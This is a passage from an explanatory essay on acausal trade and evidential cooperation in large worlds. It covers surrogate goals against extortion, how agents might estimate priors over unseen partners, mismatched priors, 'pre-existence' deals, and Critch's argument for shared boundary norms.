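*Surrogate goals* can make failed threats less harmful. As *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) explains, they are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. An agent that cares about preventing some harm also adopts the goal of preventing a second event, and responds to threats of either in the same way. If the agent's owner doesn't much mind the second event, an extortioner can threaten that instead and be just as likely to succeed, but the owner loses little if the threat is carried out. Unlike a commitment never to give in, this doesn't make the extortioner worse off. But the extortioner must believe that the agent has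 the new goal, and an agent that nobody can observe can't demonstrate this directly.

A policy of refusing extortion also needs a definition of extortion, which depends on the disagreement point. In the second example of coalitional stability, player 3 got 15 without a deal, but only 5 if the other two players pursued their shared goal. If those two demanded something in return for not pursuing it, player 3 could call the demand extortion. They could reply that they were free to pursue their own goals and owed player 3 nothing.

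A player that refuses everything it considers unfair will also reject honest partners who use a different fairness rule. In the division of the surplus, suppose player 3 thinks equal shares are fair but now sees the pair's claim before responding. If the pair demands 2/3, player 3 could accept with probability just below 3/4 instead of always refusing. The pair then expects slightly less than 1/2, so it gains nothing by demanding more than player 3 considers fair. An honest pair that uses the Nash rule still gets a deal almost three quarters of the time. But player 3 expects only about 1/4 from such pairs, compared with 1/3 if it always accepted.

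Partners who never observe each other can't make or answer demands like this. Each has to decide in advance whether to give a value system more weight because its holders can make threats. If an agent ignores threats when setting its weights, an extortioner that predicts this has nothing to gain from causing harm. If the agent takes threats into account, it gives more weight to the value systems whose holders could do the most damage, even when those holders would have traded fairly.

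## Where could probabilities over unseen partners come from?

The size of the gains from trade depends on how common an agent thinks each type is, and the Nash solution also requires a prior probability for every type. An agent that never observes its partners can't get these probabilities by counting, but researchers have suggested that it could estimate them from its own case, theories of how values arise, simulations, or a general preference for simple hypotheses.

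### Oneself as a sample

Every agent has seen at least its own civilisation. Oesterheld suggests studying the values of people who accept the argument for cooperating with similar agents elsewhere. Very few people have considered this argument, so he looks for those who probably would accept it, partly using their answers to Newcomb's problem. In this thought experiment, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave behind a second box with $1,000 in it. People who take only the closed box usually treat their choice as evidence of what the predictor did, much as cooperators in ECL treat theirs as evidence about distant agents.

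In surveys of the LessWrong community, about ten times as many people chose one box in Newcomb's problem as chose both. Members were also overwhelmingly liberal, and more concerned about animals than most people in Western countries. Among philosophers, the choice was only weakly related to other views, and none of the correlations Oesterheld lists is above 0.15. He considers all this very weak evidence about other civilisations. The first people to take up an idea are often unusual, as computer users were in 1970, and their values may depend heavily on accidents of history.

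Even a sample of one can change whether trade is worthwhile. Suppose a civilisation knows that there are two value systems, A and B, and initially considers every division of the population between them equally likely. Learning that it is an A itself raises the share of As it expects among the others from a half to two thirds. In the compromise used earlier, an A gains 2 units from each B and loses 1 unit from every other A. With twice as many As as Bs, those gains and losses cancel out, leaving the civilisation with a net loss of the 1 unit it gives up in its own production. The same reasoning applies to a B, with the two value systems swapped.

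Counting every human as a separate observation would push the expected share of human-like values close to 100%, but humans share one origin, so they are not independent samples. They also disagree a good deal. Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL*, treats other humans' values as a separate class, alongside those of evolved aliens.

### Similar reasoning, different values

An agent's own mind is its best guide to how similar agents decide. But trade requires a partner that makes decisions the same way but has different goals. The table gives two sets of probabilities that a type A civilisation might assign to any other civilisation.

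| | Values and reasoning unrelated: decides alike | Values and reasoning unrelated: decides differently | Values and reasoning related: decides alike | Values and reasoning related: decides differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wants A** | 25% | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| **Wants B** | 25% | 25% | 10% | 40% |

In both cases, half of the others want B and half decide as this civilisation does. Only the Bs that decide as it does are trading partners. If values and reasoning are unrelated, the compromise gains the civilisation 2 × 25% − 25%, or a quarter of a unit for each other civilisation. If they are related as shown, it loses a fifth of a unit for each. The civilisation therefore can't tell whether to compromise just from how common each value system and each way of deciding is. The compromise benefits the civilisation only if more than a third of those that decide as it does are Bs.

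Oesterheld argues that values and ways of deciding are unrelated in principle, because a decision theory is about how to achieve goals, whatever they are. Even sadists rewarded with hours in which to torture someone would best achieve their own goals by cooperating with each other. He also notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik both reject purely causal decision theory but have very different values. He accepts that values and ways of deciding may be related in practice, but thinks it very unlikely that the relation is strong enough to make ECL much less important. DiGiovanni, however, thinks that decisions are plausibly much more correlated among agents with the same values.

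In an example from Nguyen and Aldred's *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (2024), whether an agent should cooperate depends on how much its choice influences agents with different values. Of a million agents, 1% share the deciding agent's values. Each agent can defect by producing $1 for its own values, or cooperate by producing $3 to be split evenly among everyone's. The agent's choice makes those who share its values 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same, and everyone else 0.1 points more likely. It can expect about $30 for its values from cooperating and $21 from defecting. But if its influence on agents with different values were below about 0.07 points, roughly a third of its influence on those who share its values, defecting would be better.

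Nguyen thinks the true ratio is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile, though she and Aldred call this highly contested. They also note that counterparts who are easier to influence may be less useful to cooperate with. Near-copies of an agent are easy to influence, but they already want mostly the same things. Misaligned artificial superintelligences might have the most to offer, but a human's choice may be almost no evidence about theirs.

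### What evolution and history favour

Oesterheld's other source is theory about how values arise. He expects almost all agents in the universe to have evolved or to descend from agents that did. A researcher could start with human values and ask whether biological and cultural evolution would tend to produce them elsewhere. Oesterheld thinks many extraterrestrials probably care about satisfying the preferences of at least some others, such as those able to return a favour, while few care about the Bible or the United States. He warns that it is easy to invent stories in which human values are universal.

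Such a theory would still have to identify which agents can trade. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, who reason well about acausal cooperation but care only about other Namuhs. They can't live under our laws of physics, so nobody here can do anything for them. Agents who care only about their own part of the universe aren't useful partners either, however common they are.

For those who do care about distant places, the relevant values are the ones they apply to those places, which can differ from how they want their friends to behave. Oesterheld cites experiments in which people considered how changes such as legalising marijuana would affect society in 2050. Their support depended mainly on whether they thought people would become more caring and moral, and much less on expected levels of crime or economic development. He treats the finding as an illustration, since it may not replicate or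 apply to alien civilisations.

Evolution also doesn't determine who ends up with resources. Some civilisations may destroy themselves or choose not to settle space, and others may hand control to artificial minds with different values. A theory that correctly predicted what evolved species want could therefore give the wrong weights.

How accurate the theory needs to be depends on how values are distributed. If they lie close together, a civilisation that slightly misjudges one value system will probably benefit another. If they form small, widely separated clusters, the same mistake may produce something nobody wants. Oesterheld doesn't claim to know which is closer to the truth.

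Confident predictions are also helpful only up to a point. Nguyen and Aldred quote a thought experiment by Richard Ngo in which advanced societies end up prioritising either individual happiness or meaningful relationships. With only two outcomes, each society can easily work out what the other wants. If theory predicted only one outcome, guessing would be even easier, but the societies would have nothing to trade because they would want the same thing.

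### Simulated civilisations

An agent could also simulate many young planets, let their histories run, and count how often different values emerge in the resulting civilisations. Simulating a partner whose values the agent chose would not show whether such a partner exists.

The results of simulating civilisations would depend on the starting conditions and on how often the agent thinks each occurs. The simulations would also miss rare types. A value system that never appears in 1,000 independent runs could still make up about 0.3% of civilisations, which might be a vast number of partners. Simulating whole civilisations in detail would also take an enormous amount of computing power.

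Andrew Critch, in *Acausal normalcy* (2023), objects to a different use of simulation, common in stories about acausal trade, in which one civilisation simulates a second, which is simulating the first, and so on, until they agree. He argues that it would be more efficient for each to write a proof or argument about the other, as FairBot does, because such arguments can refer to each other without an endless chain. This makes a given partner easier to predict, but doesn't give the probability that it exists.

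### Simplicity

Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s that a reasoner without evidence should give more weight to hypotheses that shorter programs can express. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight. AIXI uses this kind of prior.

The method assigns some probability to every partner that a program could describe, and it needs no observations. But that probability depends on the program's length, which depends on the programming language. If describing a value system takes 20 more bits in one language than in another, its probability is about a million times smaller in the first language. Enough evidence can overcome this difference, but an agent that never observes its partners has none, so two agents with different languages could disagree forever.

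The answer also depends on whether the programs describe agents or whole universes. A prior over agents would favour paperclip maximisers over agents with human morality, because making as many paperclips as possible is a much simpler goal. A prior over universes might not, because simple physical laws could produce evolved creatures with complicated values and hardly any paperclip maximisers. Working out what those laws produce means returning to evolutionary theory or simulation.

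### Priors that don't match

Several of the models above assume a common prior, but separated civilisations have no obvious reason to share one. Each may have learned about values from a different history, or measure simplicity using a different language, and they can't communicate. Treutlein calls dropping the assumption an important area for future work.

Without it, agents can all expect to gain from a deal that doesn't increase total output. Suppose a very large population contains three types of civilisation, A, B and C. Each civilisation can produce 1 unit for its own type or 1 unit for another. Under the proposed deal, Bs work for As, Cs work for Bs and As work for Cs. Each civilisation thinks that 60% of the others belong to the type that would help its own type, and that 20% belong to its own type. It therefore expects its type to gain 0.6 units and lose 0.2 for every other civilisation.

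The deal only moves a fixed total from one goal to another. If the three types are actually equally common, nobody gains, and otherwise at least one type loses. A common prior would rule out these beliefs, because the three types' expected gains, weighted by each type's prior probability, would average zero or less, so at least one type would have no reason to take part. When priors differ, an agent's expected gain is no longer good evidence that the deal creates value, even if the agent correctly predicts that everyone else will accept.

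Different priors can also waste part of a real gain, because agents that use them as bargaining weights will end up with different weights.

### Deals from before anyone knew who they were

Agents could honour the deal they would have made before learning their own identity, or even whether they would exist. Oesterheld supports a related idea called updatelessness, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it received its information. Armstrong discusses "pre-existence" deals, under which all agents would maximise a single joint utility function.

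Such a deal would remove Armstrong's double decrease. In his two-agent example, an agent that gives x units loses x²/2. Suppose each agent exists with probability 0.1, and its goals can be served whether it exists or not. Before an agent knows whether it exists, it has a 10% chance of having to give and a 10% chance of having a partner that gives. Because these chances are equal, it does best to agree that each will give 1 unit, just as if both were certain to exist. The expected value is 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, compared with 0.0095 under the ordinary trade, in which each agent that exists gives only 0.1 units.

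But an agent that already knows it exists would give up 0.5 for an expected return of 0.1. Armstrong therefore asks why agents would accept a deal that gives them nothing when they accept it. A supporter could reply that agents disposed to keep such deals do better on average across all the situations they might have been in. This reply is close to Gauthier's defence of constrained maximisation and faces the same objection.

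Armstrong also asks how the agents could share a common prior. The deal needs one to set the weights in the joint utility function, so the deal can't solve the problem of mismatched priors. His remaining objection is that agents would have to avoid trading with logically impossible partners, and it isn't clear how much effort they should spend on identifying them. If they included every conceivable goal, they would also include each goal's opposite, and a prior that weighted the two equally would cancel them out.

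### Partners who exist only in the agent's head

Armstrong warns that acausal trade involves extreme guesswork, because the other agents exist only in the trader's head. A merchant who misjudges what customers want finds out when the goods don't sell, but an acausal trader never learns that it has misjudged its partners, so it can go on mistaking its own preferences for theirs.

Oesterheld says he is tempted to think that environmentalists would support intervening in nature if they properly understood how much wild animals suffer. But an environmentalist might think that Oesterheld would want to leave nature alone if he spent more time contemplating its beauty. Each could then do what they already wanted and call it cooperation, which Oesterheld nicknames "superrationalizing". He suggests interpreting other agents' values only in ways they would accept, but admits that finding out what they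 would accept seems very difficult. An agent can catch some of these mistakes by asking whether it would want others to interpret its values the same way, but this would not expose a bias that everyone shares.

Armstrong notes that if all agents are unusual and distinct, it becomes almost impossible to work out which ones exist. Their designers might also have made many of them unwilling to trade acausally.

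Suppose there are 100 civilisations, each with a different goal, one unit of resources and square-root returns. They all have the same list of candidate goals, which includes the 100 real ones, but each can identify only its own. Each keeps some resources for its own goal and divides the rest equally among the other candidates. If n civilisations exist and the list has M goals, the best division multiplies each civilisation's utility by

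√(1 + (n − 1)²/(M − 1)).

| Civilisations that exist | Goals on the list | Gain from trade |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 900% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 41% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 41% |

The last two rows support Armstrong's view that enough possible partners could make up for the guesswork. In both, only one candidate in 10,000 is real, but the gain rises from 0.5% to 41% when there are 100 times as many candidates and real civilisations. However, large numbers don't help if the list grows much faster than the number of real civilisations. They also don't correct a biased list, since a civilisation whose goal is so unusual that nobody lists it receives nothing, however many others there are.

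### Norms that need less guessing

Critch thinks agents should worry less about particular partners. He argues that it is more efficient to work out what most civilisations would value and produce that, so that many of them reward the effort at once. They could also agree on norms of behaviour.

Suppose each of ten civilisations has a private concern, and all ten also share a concern that they value half as much. If each produces one unit for its private concern, each gets a value of 1. If they all produce for the shared concern, each gets 10 × 0.5 = 5. They also need to identify only one concern instead of ten. Oesterheld makes a similar case for values that many agents share, but notes that agents who care only about their private concerns would lose.

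Critch's main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as getting someone's consent before entering their home. Cells, bodies, households and countries all have boundaries. He expects other civilisations to notice this too, which would make such norms an obvious point of agreement.

He uses Payor's lemma, a logical result similar to Löb's theorem, to show that agreement doesn't require endless simulation. Let C be the claim "if there is a proof that everyone follows the norm, then everyone follows it". Suppose it is provable that all the civilisations will follow the norm if they can prove C.

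1. If everyone follows the norm, C is true.
2. A proof that everyone follows the norm would therefore also provide a proof of C.
3. A proof of C would lead everyone to follow the norm. So if there is a proof that everyone follows it, everyone does, which is C itself.
4. These steps prove C, so everyone follows the norm.

The argument applies only to civilisations that have adopted this rule for the same norm, so the prior also has to cover how many have done so.

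In a comment on Critch's post, Wei Dai asked why civilisations would settle on norms instead of working out their ultimate values and merging them into one utility function. Critch replied that they would first have to decide how to merge and how to deal with anyone who exaggerated their preferences to gain influence, which he considers questions about boundaries. Dai also suggested that most of the agents might be unaligned AIs that other civilisations had created by accident, which would make their values even harder to predict. Another commenter expected the agents that expand most aggressively to control most of the resources. If so, the civilisations with the most to offer could be ones that rarely respect boundaries, even if such respect is common among civilisations overall.

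Critch doesn't claim that every civilisation will discover or obey these norms. His argument is most plausible for norms that nearly any group of agents would need to live together. But such norms mainly rule out certain ways of treating others, so a civilisation that wants the gains from trade still has to estimate what its partners value and how much of its resources to spend on them.
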